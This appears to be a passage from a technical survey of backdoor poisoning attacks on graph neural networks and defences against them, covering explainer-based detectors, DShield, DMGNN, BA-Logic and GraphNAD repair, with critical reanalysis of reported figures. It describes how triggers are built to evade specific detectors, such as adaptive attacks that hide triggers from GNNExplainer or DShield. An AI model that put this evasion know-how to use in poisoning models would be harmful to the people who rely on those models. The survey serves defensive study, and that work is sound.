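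$$\min_{M^V, M^E}\; L(y, \hat y^S) + \lambda\left(\|M^E\| + \|M^V\| + H(M^E) + H(M^V)\right)$$

Here $M^V$ and $M^E$ are the node and edge weights (the masks), and $L(y, \hat y^S)$ is the model's classification loss on the masked graph alone. The norms keep the selection small, and the entropy terms $H$ push each weight towards 0 or 1. The nodes and edges that keep a high weight form the explanatory subgraph.

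The evidence for a clean molecule's class is usually scattered over many atoms and bonds, so a small subgraph captures only some of it. If the molecule is poisoned, however, the trigger alone should be enough for the model to predict the class.

### The explainability score

Jiang and Li turned this difference into what they describe as the first backdoor detector for GNNs. Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, $S$ the explanatory subgraph, and $G \setminus S$ the graph without it. They compute

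- fidelity, $f(G) - f(G \setminus S)$, the drop in probability when the important part is removed;
- infidelity, $f(G) - f(S)$, the drop when only the important part is kept.

The explainability score (ES) is fidelity minus infidelity. The term $f(G)$ cancels, which leaves $f(S) - f(G \setminus S)$. Suppose the model gives the target class a probability of 0.93 on the trigger alone and 0.10 on the rest of the graph. The ES is then 0.83. For a clean graph with corresponding values of 0.70 and 0.60, the ES is 0.10.

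The defender computes the ES of some graphs known to be clean and takes the highest value as the threshold. When an incoming graph scores above the threshold, the defender deletes its most important edges and classifies it again. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, this lowered SBA's ASR from 77% to 5%. On AIDS, a set of 2,000 molecules labelled by activity against HIV, the defense lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

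Most of the poisoned graphs that escaped detection were sparse. In a graph with few edges, removing any edge harms the prediction, so the trigger no longer stands out. One unusual graph in the clean set can also raise the threshold for all the others.

### XGBD works without clean graphs

Guan, Du and Liu (2023), in *XGBD*, wanted a detector that needs no clean set. They started from a method for images, which trains a model for a few epochs and flags the samples it has learned fastest. On graphs this worked badly. After one epoch, only 29% of the flagged graphs in AIDS were poisoned, and 38% in ENZYMES, a set of protein structures. XGBD therefore adds an explainer:

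1. Train a model on the poisoned dataset with the loss $(\ell - \gamma)^2$, where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\gamma = 0.5$. This is meant to hold the loss on clean graphs near 0.5 while the easier poisoned graphs fall below it.
2. Extract an explanatory subgraph of at most four nodes (six for ENZYMES) from every training graph.
3. Add the subgraph's immediate neighbours, in case the explainer missed part of the trigger.
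4. Feed the result back to the model and flag the graph if the loss is below 0.00001.

A loss that low means that the model gives the label a probability of 99.999% based on only a few nodes. The reasoning behind the first step is weak, since the formula also penalises a loss below 0.5. In an ablation on MUTAG, this step raised accuracy only from 95% to 98%, and the 95% figure had a standard deviation of five points.

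XGBD classified 92% to 98% of training graphs correctly under SBA, GTA and an attack that uses an explainer to place its trigger. But only 10% of the graphs were poisoned, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 90% accurate. Guan and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector rates a random poisoned graph as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Against GTA, XGBD's AUC was 0.88 on both MUTAG and ENZYMES but 0.74 on AIDS, where a detector designed for image models reached 0.84.

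Its default explainer, SubgraphX, is also slow. It takes 88 seconds per graph, so checking all 600 graphs in ENZYMES would take almost 15 hours. PGExplainer, a faster tool, needed about one second per graph and gave broadly similar results. Because the method doesn't use a clean set, the defender also has to choose the loss threshold without knowing which graphs are poisoned. Guan and colleagues leave automating this choice to future work.

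### Seven metrics and a vote

*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) first tests whether explainers find triggers. In a MUTAG example, GNNExplainer kept all six trigger edges. In a protein graph it mixed trigger nodes with clean ones, and in a citation graph it kept every trigger node but missed most trigger edges. Two other explainers were just as inconsistent.

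Their detector therefore uses the explanatory subgraph as one source of evidence among several. It computes seven metrics for each graph:

- **Prediction confidence:** the model's highest class probability when it sees only the explanatory subgraph. A trigger should raise it.
- **Explainability score:** a version of Jiang and Li's ES based on the distance between the whole probability vector and the label. It should be higher for poisoned graphs.
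- **Connectivity:** the number of node pairs in the explanatory subgraph that share an edge in the original graph, relative to the number of nodes. Most triggers are connected, so this should be higher.
- **Node degree variance:** how much the number of edges per node varies across the whole graph. This is the only metric that doesn't use the explainer.
- **Subgraph node degree variance:** the same quantity within the explanatory subgraph, which should be higher when it mixes trigger nodes with ordinary ones.
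- **Elbow:** the training epoch at which the explainer's loss falls most steeply. A strong trigger is easy to find, so the elbow should come early.
- **Curvature:** one minus the explainer's normalised loss at the elbow. It should be larger for poisoned graphs.

In a ring of six nodes, every node has two edges, so the degree variance is 0. If an attacker adds edges so that four consecutive nodes are all connected to each other, the six nodes have 4, 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 edges, and the variance rises to 0.67.

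Small triggers can reverse the pattern in the last two metrics, making the elbow later and the curvature smaller than in clean graphs. Downer and colleagues therefore measure how many standard deviations each value lies from the average for clean graphs.

The defender sets the thresholds by computing all seven metrics on 50 clean graphs. A metric counts as positive if it is above the 75th percentile of the clean values, or below the 25th for metrics where low values are suspicious. The detector flags a graph when enough metrics are positive, with two recommended as the minimum.

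Like ES, this detector depends on clean data. Fifty clean graphs are a small fraction of a dataset of thousands but more than a quarter of MUTAG. Results against the random attack were similar with only 20. Making sure the graphs are clean is harder than getting enough of them, because nobody can check their labels by eye.

### Results by attack

Downer and colleagues tested six attacks on up to six datasets. Their random attack is SBA, and the clean-label attack uses similar random subgraphs. LIN (low-importance node) uses an explainer to place the trigger on the nodes that matter least. TRAP uses the gradients of a substitute model to choose which edges to change in each graph, so its trigger has no fixed pattern. Motif-Backdoor uses patterns of three or four nodes that recur in natural graphs. They left out GTA because of problems with its source code.

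The sixth attack is designed to evade the paper's own detector. A small network adds edges one at a time, selecting those that GNNExplainer is likely to give a low weight. The attacker then retrains a substitute classifier on the altered graphs and repeats the process, so that the trigger keeps working but still gets low weights from GNNExplainer.

The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the datasets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned graphs that the detector flags). The last column gives the estimated F1 of a rule that flags every graph.

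| Attack | Seven metrics (positives required) | ES | XGBD | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.809 (3) | 0.537 | 0.608 | 0.64 |
| Clean-label | 0.828 (1) | 0.506 | 0.571 | 0.93 |
| LIN | 0.797 (2) | 0.569 | 0.741 | 0.65 |
| TRAP | 0.790 (2) | 0.617 | 0.450 | 0.72 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 0.744 (1) | 0.286 | 0.193 | 0.73 |
| Adaptive | 0.723 (2) | 0.569 | 0.392 | 0.62 |

The estimate comes from a mismatch between the poisoning rate and the reported accuracy. The attacks poisoned 20% of the training graphs. When the rule requires all seven metrics, it flags almost nothing, so its accuracy should be close to the share of clean graphs, about 80%. The reported accuracy is 13% for the clean-label attack and between 42% and 55% for the others. The graphs used for these scores must therefore have included a much larger share of poisoned ones, about 87% in the clean-label case. If a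 share $p$ of the graphs is poisoned, flagging every graph gives precision $p$, recall 1 and an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$.

Another experiment supports this. When Downer and colleagues loosened the thresholds to the median of the clean values, nearly every graph had at least one positive metric, and the clean-label F1 rose to 0.933. They suggest that requiring only one positive metric works best against clean-label attacks because the triggers are subtle. A simpler explanation is that most of the test graphs were poisoned, so a rule that flags more graphs scores higher.

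The seven metrics clearly beat this baseline against the random, LIN and adaptive attacks. These results provide no evidence that the metrics detect clean-label triggers and very little that they detect Motif-Backdoor, although accuracy on Motif-Backdoor is more favorable (70% with two positives, compared with 58% for flagging everything). ES falls below the baseline for every attack, and XGBD does for all but LIN. This is partly because half the graphs in the test are poisoned, and a detector that flags few graphs scores poorly on F1 in that setting.

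Downer and colleagues say that their method beats both older detectors in 34 of 36 combinations of attack and dataset. The table of results contains only 34 combinations, because Motif-Backdoor was too weak to test on two datasets, and the method wins 32 of them. The count of 32 uses the best number of positives for each combination, which a defender could not know. The method wins 30 when the number is fixed at two for every combination.

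In practice, poisoned graphs would be much rarer. Each threshold is set to mark about a quarter of clean graphs as suspicious. If 50 of 1,000 training graphs are poisoned and one positive metric is enough, the detector will flag at least 238 clean graphs. A defender with data to spare might discard every flagged graph, but the list would be little help in identifying the poisoned ones.

The adaptive attack is a weaker test than its name suggests, because it hides the trigger from GNNExplainer's edge weights but doesn't try to keep the variance of node degrees or the explainer's loss curve normal. Elbow and curvature were the metrics that most often detected it. An attacker who penalised all seven metrics during training would be harder to catch.

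### Repeated, scattered and natural-looking triggers

An attacker can also make the explanation misleading, for example by putting two copies of a trigger in a graph when either one is enough to activate the backdoor. The explainer may pick out only one copy. Removing it leaves the other in place, so $f(G \setminus S)$ stays high and the ES is close to zero. XGBD should work better here, because a single copy is enough to keep the loss on the subgraph low.

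Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in node classification. Their defence, *E-SAGE*, scores each edge around a test node by integrated gradients, a measure of how much the prediction changes as the edge's weight grows from 0 to 1. A trigger's edge usually scores far higher than any other. But when an attack on test data attached several subgraphs to one node, some harmful edges made others look unimportant, so E-SAGE cuts the highest-scoring edge, recomputes the scores and repeats.

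E-SAGE needs no clean data. It lowered UGBA's ASR from 80% to 6% on Cora and from 98% to 0.1% on Flickr, although on Cora it also reduced a clean model's accuracy from 82.9% to 77.7%. Yuan and colleagues report that it also worked against two or three triggers on the same node. However, the published algorithm cuts at most roughly a quarter of a node's edges. A node with four ordinary neighbours and three triggers has seven edges, so the algorithm makes at most two cuts and leaves at least one trigger in place.

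The TRAP attack does not confine its changes to one compact patch. XGBD, which assumes that a few nodes contain the whole trigger, did worse on TRAP than on random triggers. ES did better, and on two networks of film actors it reached 0.786 and 0.875 and beat the seven metrics. A scattered trigger can still be detected because the model has to depend on it more than on anything else.

A trigger that looks like a natural feature of the target class is a more basic problem. If a chemical group makes molecules toxic, a clean model will depend on it heavily, and an explainer will highlight it in clean graphs too. If an attacker uses that group as the trigger, the detector has little to distinguish poisoned graphs from clean ones. This may be why Motif-Backdoor was hard to detect. Downer and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its small triggers, but they tested only 26 attacks, too few to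 tell which explanation is right.

Newer attacks go further in this direction. In *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025), the trigger is a type of node with its own meaning in the data, and every label stays correct. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) plants several triggers in one model, each leading to a different class, and adds them to the graphs without replacing existing structure. The detectors above examine each graph separately, so they should still work against several target classes as long as each graph carries one trigger. The semantic attack looks more dangerous, because clean graphs can contain the same type of node.

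Some defences don't use explainers. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) defends graph classifiers that several parties train together without pooling their data. Like the randomised subsampling in the SBA paper, its defence uses a majority vote, but it splits each test graph into 30 subgraphs instead of sampling node pairs at random. For some graphs, a proof again covers any trigger up to a certain size.

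### DMGNN searches for the change that flips a prediction

The explainers described so far look for the part of a graph that supports a prediction. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would alter the prediction. If a node is assigned to the target class only because of a trigger, removing the trigger should be such a change, even when the trigger's features look typical. *DMGNN* uses this idea to defend node classification and leaves the classification of whole graphs to future work.

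The defence has two stages. To find candidate triggers, the defender adds noise to the graph by randomly switching edges on and off, then trains a network to reconstruct it. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_d$$

The counterfactual loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when the reconstructed graph no longer receives the original prediction. The distribution loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ keeps the reconstruction close to the original graph, so the network cannot flip the prediction by making large changes. The experiments use $\lambda = 0.1$.

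The defender doesn't know the target class, so the search runs over every class. If adding the explanation found for one class to samples from other classes consistently makes the model predict that class, that class is probably the target.

This gives several possible explanations for each node, many of which contain edges unrelated to the attack. The second stage, reverse sampling pruning, narrows them down. It starts from a random graph in which each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of being linked, and removes the noise step by step while steering towards graphs that the model assigns to the target class. When the model's confidence reaches 0.9, the defender compares the candidates and deletes the one whose removal makes the model most confident in some other class.

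The experiments poisoned 3% of the training data. The ASR before and after the defence was:

| Dataset | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.4% → 0.5% | 94.3% → 1.1% | 95.6% → 1.4% |
| Pubmed | 85.5% → 0.9% | 89.4% → 1.5% | 89.9% → 2.1% |
| Flickr | 87.9% → 1.3% | 91.7% → 1.7% | 92.2% → 2.5% |
| OGB-arxiv | 90.6% → 0.7% | 95.4% → 0.9% | 94.9% → 1.3% |

Accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 percentage points. Both stages mattered, since DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv was still 71.8% without the counterfactual loss, and accuracy on Pubmed dropped by more than 20% without reverse sampling.

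As with OD, some of these ASRs look implausibly low. On Pubmed the defended classifier got 16% to 18% of clean nodes wrong, so ordinary errors alone should have put more of the test nodes in the target class than the reported 0.9% to 2.1%. The paper doesn't report precision or recall for the triggers themselves, which would have shown whether the method found them.

The search changes only edges, so it cannot remove a trigger in the node features. It was also not tested against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could attach two triggers to each node, as in the ES example, so that deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged.

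## Detecting poisoned nodes whose labels are true

DMGNN looks for edges whose removal changes a node's prediction. On training data, this works because the attacker has given the poisoned node a false label. If a paper on neural networks is labelled "genetic algorithms", only the trigger supports that label, and removing the trigger returns the prediction to neural networks. Many detectors rely on this mismatch between label and content as an unstated assumption. *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced MAD, makes the assumption explicit. It calls DMGNN and RIGBD "label transformation-based" defences and argues that neither can handle a clean-label attack.

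In a clean-label attack, the poisoned node already belongs to the target class, so the model still predicts that class if the defender removes the trigger. In an early poster on these attacks, Xu and Picek (2022) similarly argued that a poisoned input consistent with its label is less likely to be filtered out as an outlier. At test time, the attacker attaches triggers to nodes from other classes, and removing the trigger then changes the prediction. The difficulty is therefore mainly in cleaning the training data.

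Researchers disagree about how often an attacker would have to leave the true labels in place, which depends on who assigns them. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, say that changing labels is usually impractical, citing Twitter's fake-account labels, which are stored in a well-protected back-end system. Dai and colleagues used nearly the same example to argue the opposite, because many such labels start as reports from other users.

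### True labels also make the attack harder

When a poisoned node's label is true, a model can learn it from the node's ordinary features and neighbours, so training does little to make the model rely on the trigger. Zhang and colleagues restricted the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks to nodes of the target class, calling these versions GTA-C, UGBA-C and DPGBA-C. With 100 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, their attack success rates were 38.4%, 71.1% and 64.2%. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes raised none of these rates by more than 0.4 percentage points. On Cora, trigger nodes made up only 42% of the three nodes that GNNExplainer ranked most important under UGBA-C, and 21% under GTA-C.

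Their own attack, BA-Logic, makes the model depend on the trigger. It first selects target-class nodes that a clean model finds hard to classify, using the score

$$U(v) = \left(1 - p(y_t \mid v)\right) - \sum_c p(c \mid v)\log p(c \mid v)$$

where $p(c \mid v)$ is the probability of class $c$ and $y_t$ is the target class. With three classes and the target listed first, the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) scores 0.49 and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) scores 1.69. The attacker poisons the second node, because its ordinary features compete less with the trigger.

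BA-Logic then trains its trigger generator with the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_v \max\left(0,\; T - \left(\sum_{g} S(g) - \sum_{u} S(u)\right)\right)$$

Here $S$ measures how strongly the target-class score responds to a small change in a node's features. The first inner sum covers the trigger nodes, and the second covers the clean nodes that influence $v$. The penalty is zero once the first sum exceeds the second by the margin $T$. On a GCN, BA-Logic's ASR on Cora was 98.5%, compared with 68.3% for UGBA-C. BA-Logic's ASR was at least 96.7% on Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point.

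The paper also offers a theorem to explain why unimportant triggers fail, but its measurements are better evidence. The theorem's upper bound on the chance of a successful attack contains the factor $2d$, where $d$ is the number of features. On a graph like Cora, with over 1,400 non-negative features and four neighbours per node, the bound is in the hundreds at best, so it doesn't limit a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

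Other clean-label attacks write the trigger into the poisoned node's own features. GCBA changes these features so that the node's representation moves closer to those of target-class nodes. PerCBA trains a generator to produce the changes.

### How DShield classifies earlier defences

Yu, Ma and colleagues, in *DShield*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, set out to handle false and true labels with one defence. They divide earlier defences into three groups and find a weak assumption in each:

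- **Preprocessing** changes the graph before training to break up triggers. Prune relies on dissimilar triggers, which UGBA avoids.
- **Detection** scans a model's predictions for signs of poisoning. XGBD assumes that a prediction based on a small subgraph is suspicious, but GNNs also classify many clean nodes from small subgraphs. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which comes from image classification, assumes that the loss falls faster on poisoned samples. That may not hold for nodes, which influence each other through their edges.
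- **Poison suppression** tries to stop the backdoor from forming during training. Random smoothing trains on random subgraphs and masks some features, on the assumption that this will destroy the trigger. It also destroys useful information, and the researchers who introduced GCBA had already found it ineffective against their attack.

The groups classify defences more by when they act than by what they look for. DShield belongs to the last two groups because it finds suspicious nodes and then trains the model against them.

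### Two signals for two kinds of attack

DShield uses *semantic drift* to detect false labels. An ordinary classifier learns to place poisoned nodes near real members of the target class because they carry that class's label, whereas a model trained without labels places them far away.

To find poisoned nodes whose labels are true, a defender can look for *attribute over-emphasis*. A classifier that has learned a feature trigger depends heavily on the altered features, so the features that matter most to its predictions are unusually similar across the poisoned nodes.

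The method has seven steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, backdoor included.
2. Train a second model without labels. It sees two altered copies of the graph, with some edges dropped and some features masked, and learns to represent each node similarly in both. It must also reconstruct the features, which helps keep similar nodes from drifting apart.
3. Within each class, measure the distance between every pair of labelled nodes in both models, and record how much larger it is in the second model.
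4. Use the classifier's gradients to find the features that support each node's label. Compress these features with UMAP, a method for reducing the number of dimensions, and measure the distances between nodes again.
5. Combine the two sets of distances, giving more weight to the set that varies more. Run HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, and treat every node outside the majority cluster as a suspect.
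6. Decide which class is the target by measuring how far its suspects lie from its normal nodes. Return the suspects in all other classes to the training data.
7. Train a final classifier on the normal nodes while unlearning the remaining suspects.

Step 3 computes

$$D_s = \max(D_{ssl} - D_{sl},\, 0)$$

where $D_{sl}$ is the distance in the classifier and $D_{ssl}$ the distance in the model trained without labels. Suppose a falsely labelled node is 2 units from a normal node in the classifier and 9 units away in the other model. The difference is 7. If the label is true, the second distance might be only 3, which leaves a difference of 1 and nothing to detect. Step 4 has to take over.

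In step 6, a class counts as the target if its score is far from the median for all classes. The published formula reverses the inequality and would select the ordinary classes, but the discussion of the threshold makes the intention clear.

The loss in step 7 is $\mathcal{L}_{clf} - \gamma\log\mathcal{L}_{penalty}$. The first term is the usual loss on normal nodes. The second lowers the total loss when the model gets the suspect nodes' labels wrong, and the logarithm reduces the effect of each further increase in $\mathcal{L}_{penalty}$.

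DShield needs no clean data and no knowledge of the target class or the trigger's size, but it assumes that at least half the nodes carrying each label are clean. Otherwise, the poisoned nodes could form the majority cluster. By the paper's count, an average class on Cora has about 77 labelled nodes, so the limit would be about 38 poisoned nodes, and the tests used up to 30.

The defender also has to choose many settings without knowing which attack to tune for. The example commands in the paper's appendix use different settings on the same graph for UGBA and for a mixture of UGBA with another attack.

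### Results against false and true labels

Yu and colleagues poisoned 10 nodes on Cora, 40 on Pubmed, 80 on Flickr and 160 on OGB-arxiv. The ASR on a GCN before and after DShield was:

| Attack | Labels | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | false | 96.2% → 0.7% | 96.5% → 0.7% | 95.2% → 0.5% | 52.1% → 0.9% |
| UGBA | false | 97.5% → 1.3% | 93.3% → 2.2% | 94.8% → 3.5% | 99.4% → 0.0% |
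| DPGBA | false | 96.2% → 2.7% | 87.4% → 0.0% | 19.9% → 0.3% | not tested |
| GCBA | true | 81.7% → 1.1% | 78.9% → 1.9% | 60.5% → 1.7% | 26.8% → 0.0% |
| PerCBA | true | 84.9% → 3.4% | 100% → 8.1% | 7.1% → 0.0% | 18.1% → 0.0% |

Three of the clean-label results on the larger graphs are weak evidence that DShield works, because the attacks rarely succeeded there even without a defense. The test on a GAT is fairer because PerCBA's undefended ASR was 99.1% on Flickr and 92.8% on OGB-arxiv. DShield reduced both to almost zero.

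None of the six baselines stopped both clean-label attacks across the four graphs. Prune raised GCBA's attack success rate on Cora from 81.7% to 99.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute this increase to Prune removing normal edges that had diluted the poisoned nodes' influence. The baselines did not include OD or RIGBD.

DShield had some clear failures. On OGB-arxiv, it left an ASR of 35.7% against GB-FGSM, whose trigger is a single attached node, and on a GAT it left 31.9% against GTA. The 35.9% it left against SBA on Pubmed is probably less serious, because in most of the paper's Pubmed comparisons, a model trained on an unpoisoned graph also put 38% to 40% of trigger-bearing nodes in the target class.

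That baseline also means that DShield's near-zero results on Pubmed can't come from restoring a clean model's predictions. The unlearning step probably trains the classifier to avoid the target class whenever something resembles a trigger. This lowers ASR, but it could also make the classifier mislabel genuine members of the target class with similar features or neighbours. Clean accuracy on Cora fell by 3.6 points under GCBA and 6.3 under DPGBA, though these experiments don't isolate the cause.

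The ablations support the view that the two signals defend against different attacks. Without the feature-reconstruction loss, UGBA's ASR on Cora rose to 63.8%, while GCBA's stayed at 0.3%. Without UMAP, GCBA's rose to 74.5%, while UGBA's was 0.1%. However, replacing the selective dropping of edges and features with random dropping gave the same UGBA result on Cora as removing the reconstruction loss, down to the standard deviations, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

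Yu and colleagues also adapted DShield to graph classification and reduced every ASR to 4.3% or less. But the classifiers' accuracy was at most 35% on ENZYMES and 41% on MNIST (handwritten digits converted to graphs), so these results are weak evidence that the defence preserves a useful model.

### Attackers who know about DShield

Yu and colleagues built two adaptive attacks. AdaDA extends UGBA with a loss that pulls poisoned nodes towards normal target-class nodes in a model trained without labels. AdaCA extends GCBA in the same way, but uses features compressed by UMAP. On Cora, DShield reduced AdaDA's ASR from 84.5% to 4.4% and AdaCA's from 89.9% to 0.7%. On Pubmed, AdaDA's ASR was still 32.6% under DShield, which is again below the baseline for a clean model. But DShield's clean accuracy against AdaDA dropped by about six points on Pubmed and seven on Cora.

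Mixing attacks with different target classes didn't work much better. The success rate of UGBA combined with GCBA fell from 88.1% to 3.9% on Cora, while GCBA combined with PerCBA still had a 13.4% success rate on Pubmed.

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the attacker must finish the triggers before the defender trains the models used to inspect them, so the attacker never sees the exact models to evade. This is a real obstacle, but attackers already use substitute models to build triggers for unknown classifiers, and they could train against several versions of DShield's models at once. Each adaptive attack also targeted only one of the two signals.

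### Subgraph triggers with true labels

DShield's experiments cover attached triggers with false labels and feature triggers with both false and true labels, but not attached triggers with true labels, the combination BA-Logic uses. The DShield paper defines clean-label attacks as attacks that change node features but not the graph's structure. It counts only two such attacks on node classification, although its reference list includes another clean-label attack, *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024).

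DShield will probably have trouble detecting BA-Logic. A true label removes most of the semantic drift. The second signal examines the labelled node's own features, but BA-Logic puts the decisive features in the attached trigger nodes, which have no labels and never enter the clustering. Nobody has reported how DShield performs against BA-Logic. Zhang and colleagues did not test BA-Logic against DShield, and Yang and colleagues left DShield out of the main comparison for PRAETORIAN.

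The defences that Zhang and colleagues did test failed to stop BA-Logic. Its ASR was at least 95% against Prune and GNNGuard on all four graphs, and at least 93% against RIGBD. Zhang and colleagues also designed four defences that penalise a model for depending too heavily on particular samples, but the best of these still left an ASR of 80% on OGB-arxiv.

They attribute RIGBD's failure to the missing cue, since removing a trigger from a correctly labelled node shouldn't change its prediction much. Their other results don't fit this explanation. RIGBD cut UGBA-C to 0.33% or less on every graph, even though UGBA-C's poisoned nodes are also correctly labelled. BA-Logic also chooses nodes that a clean model is unsure about, so removing the trigger ought to change their predictions more easily than most. The strength of BA-Logic's triggers may matter more than the labels.

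MAD is a better candidate for detecting this kind of attack, because none of its three checks compares a node with its label. But the only clean-label attack in its tests was UGBA-C, which is much weaker than BA-Logic.

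## Repairing a trained model with clean data

MAD and DShield search the training data for poisoned samples and then train a new model. A defender without the training data must instead repair the trained model's weights, usually with a small set of clean samples.

Three common methods for repairing a backdoored model with clean data are borrowed from image classification. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the clean samples, which may make the model forget the trigger. Neuron pruning removes neurons that hardly respond to clean samples, since they may serve only the backdoor. Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activations as well as its outputs.

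### Why clean data hardly reaches the trigger's neurons

Take a single neuron with activation $h$, connected to the score of the target class $t$ by a weight $v$. For one training sample, the gradient of the usual classification loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \left(p_t - \mathbb{1}[y = t]\right) h$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the target class, and $\mathbb{1}[y=t]$ is 1 if the sample belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. If the neuron responds only to the trigger, $h$ is close to zero on every clean sample, and so is the gradient. The first factor is small too, because a backdoored model already classifies clean samples well.

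Suppose $h$ is 5 when the trigger is present and 0.02 on a clean graph, and the model gives the target class a probability of 0.1 on that clean graph. The gradient with respect to $v$ is then $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$. At a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand such steps lower $v$ by only 0.002. If $v$ started at 2, it ends at 1.998, and the backdoor is almost unchanged.

In real networks, most neurons help process both clean samples and triggers, so fine-tuning on clean data weakens the backdoor, and more data weakens it further.

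Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, showed that repairing an image classifier can depend heavily on the amount of clean data. They planted a small patch trigger in a classifier with about 11 million weights and tried several published repairs. The distillation method NAD lowered ASR from 95.7% to 1.9% with 100 clean images per class, but only to 88.8% with 10 per class. The pruning method ANP removed the backdoor with 10 images per class, but accuracy fell from 91% to 65%. With so few samples, it is hard to tell a neuron that responds to the trigger from one that responds to an uncommon kind of image.

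Pruning also did badly against faint triggers spread over the whole image. With 100 images per class, ANP left an ASR of 34% for one such trigger and 47% for another. Li and colleagues suggest that such triggers affect most neurons a little, so removing a few neurons isn't enough.

One method keeps all the trained weights and adjusts only the means and standard deviations in the normalisation layers, which number fewer than 10,000. With 10 images per class, it left an attack success rate of 1.9%, and accuracy stayed at 90%. However, it doesn't rely on clean images alone, because it first reconstructs an approximate trigger and adds it to them.

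They also argue that a defender should repair a model only after detecting a backdoor in it. When they ran the repairs on a model with no backdoor, ANP lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points and NAD lowered it by less than one.

### How much clean data fine-tuning needs on graphs

GraphNAD adapts NAD to graphs. As noted earlier, its motivating claim, that 20% clean data is enough for fine-tuning and 15% for distillation, held only for the GIN. Zhang and colleagues took the measurements on PROTEINS, a set of 1,113 protein graphs in two classes, under the GTA attack. Without a repair, the average ASR was 93.88%. Afterwards it was:

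| Clean data | Fine-tuning: GCN | GAT | GIN | Distillation: GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (56 graphs) | 84.37% | 85.98% | 42.45% | 72.47% | 79.46% | 41.08% |
| 10% (111 graphs) | 79.72% | 63.34% | 35.82% | 69.58% | 52.02% | 30.87% |
| 15% (167 graphs) | 72.09% | 58.38% | 27.34% | 47.70% | 31.58% | 23.44% |
| 20% (223 graphs) | 63.42% | 38.93% | 22.86% | 59.21% | 23.49% | 20.95% |

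On the GCN, both methods left an attack success rate of about 60% even with 20% clean data, so the claim understates the problem GraphNAD is meant to solve.

The percentages also make it hard to see how small these sets are. GraphNAD's 3% is about 33 graphs. The experiments train on 80% of the data and draw the clean samples from the rest, which is the test split. The 20% in the last row is about 223 graphs, as many as the whole test split, so either the model was tested on graphs it had just trained on, or the clean graphs came from somewhere else.

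The GIN is by far the easiest of the three models to repair, and it is the default in GraphNAD's main experiments. But fine-tuning it on 5% of the data lowered its accuracy to 59.65%, barely above the 59.6% it would get by always predicting the larger class.

### How GraphNAD works

The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the clean graphs for 10 epochs, then freeze it. This copy is the teacher.
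2. For each layer of both models, work out how strongly the model responds to each node.
3. Measure how the activations change from one layer to another in both models.
4. Train the original model, the student, for 30 epochs to match the teacher on both measures while still classifying the clean graphs correctly.

The response in step 2 is what image researchers call attention. In a layer with $C$ channels, the attention on node $v$ is

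$$a_v = \frac{d_v}{d_{\max}}\left(|h_{v1}|^p + |h_{v2}|^p + \dots + |h_{vC}|^p\right)$$

Here $h_{vi}$ is the node's activation in channel $i$, $d_v is its number of edges, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of edges of any node in the graph. A larger $p$ gives strong activations more weight, and $p = 2$ worked best overall. With $p = 2$ and $d_{\max} = 4$, a node with activations 3 and 1 and four edges has attention 1 × (9 + 1) = 10, while a node with activations 1 and 1 and two edges has attention 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1. With $p = 1$, the values would be 4 and 1.

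The degree factor makes this method specific to graphs, since pixels have no degree. It gives the most weight to well-connected nodes, which seems to suit dense triggers such as SBA's.

GraphNAD collects the attention values of layer $l$ in a vector $\mathcal{A}^l$, scales it to unit length (written $\psi$), and penalises the distance between teacher $T$ and student $S$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AD} = \left\|\psi(\mathcal{A}_T^l) - \psi(\mathcal{A}_S^l)\right\|_2$$

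Step 3 uses the raw activations, written $F^i$ for layer $i$. For layers $i$ and $j$ it computes their normalised difference,

$$R^{ij} = \frac{F^i - F^j}{\|F^i - F^j\|_2}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{RC}$ sums the distance between the student's $R^{ij}$ and the teacher's over all pairs of layers. It uses a sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of values onto lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move to match. The loss is meant to get more information out of each clean graph. A two-layer network has only one pair of layers, compared with three in a three-layer network, and Zhang and colleagues warn that GraphNAD may do worse on networks with fewer than three layers.

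The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(F_S(x), y) + \beta\sum_{l}\mathcal{L}_{AD}(F_T^l(x), F_S^l(x)) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{RC}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss and the experiments set $\beta = \gamma = 1$.

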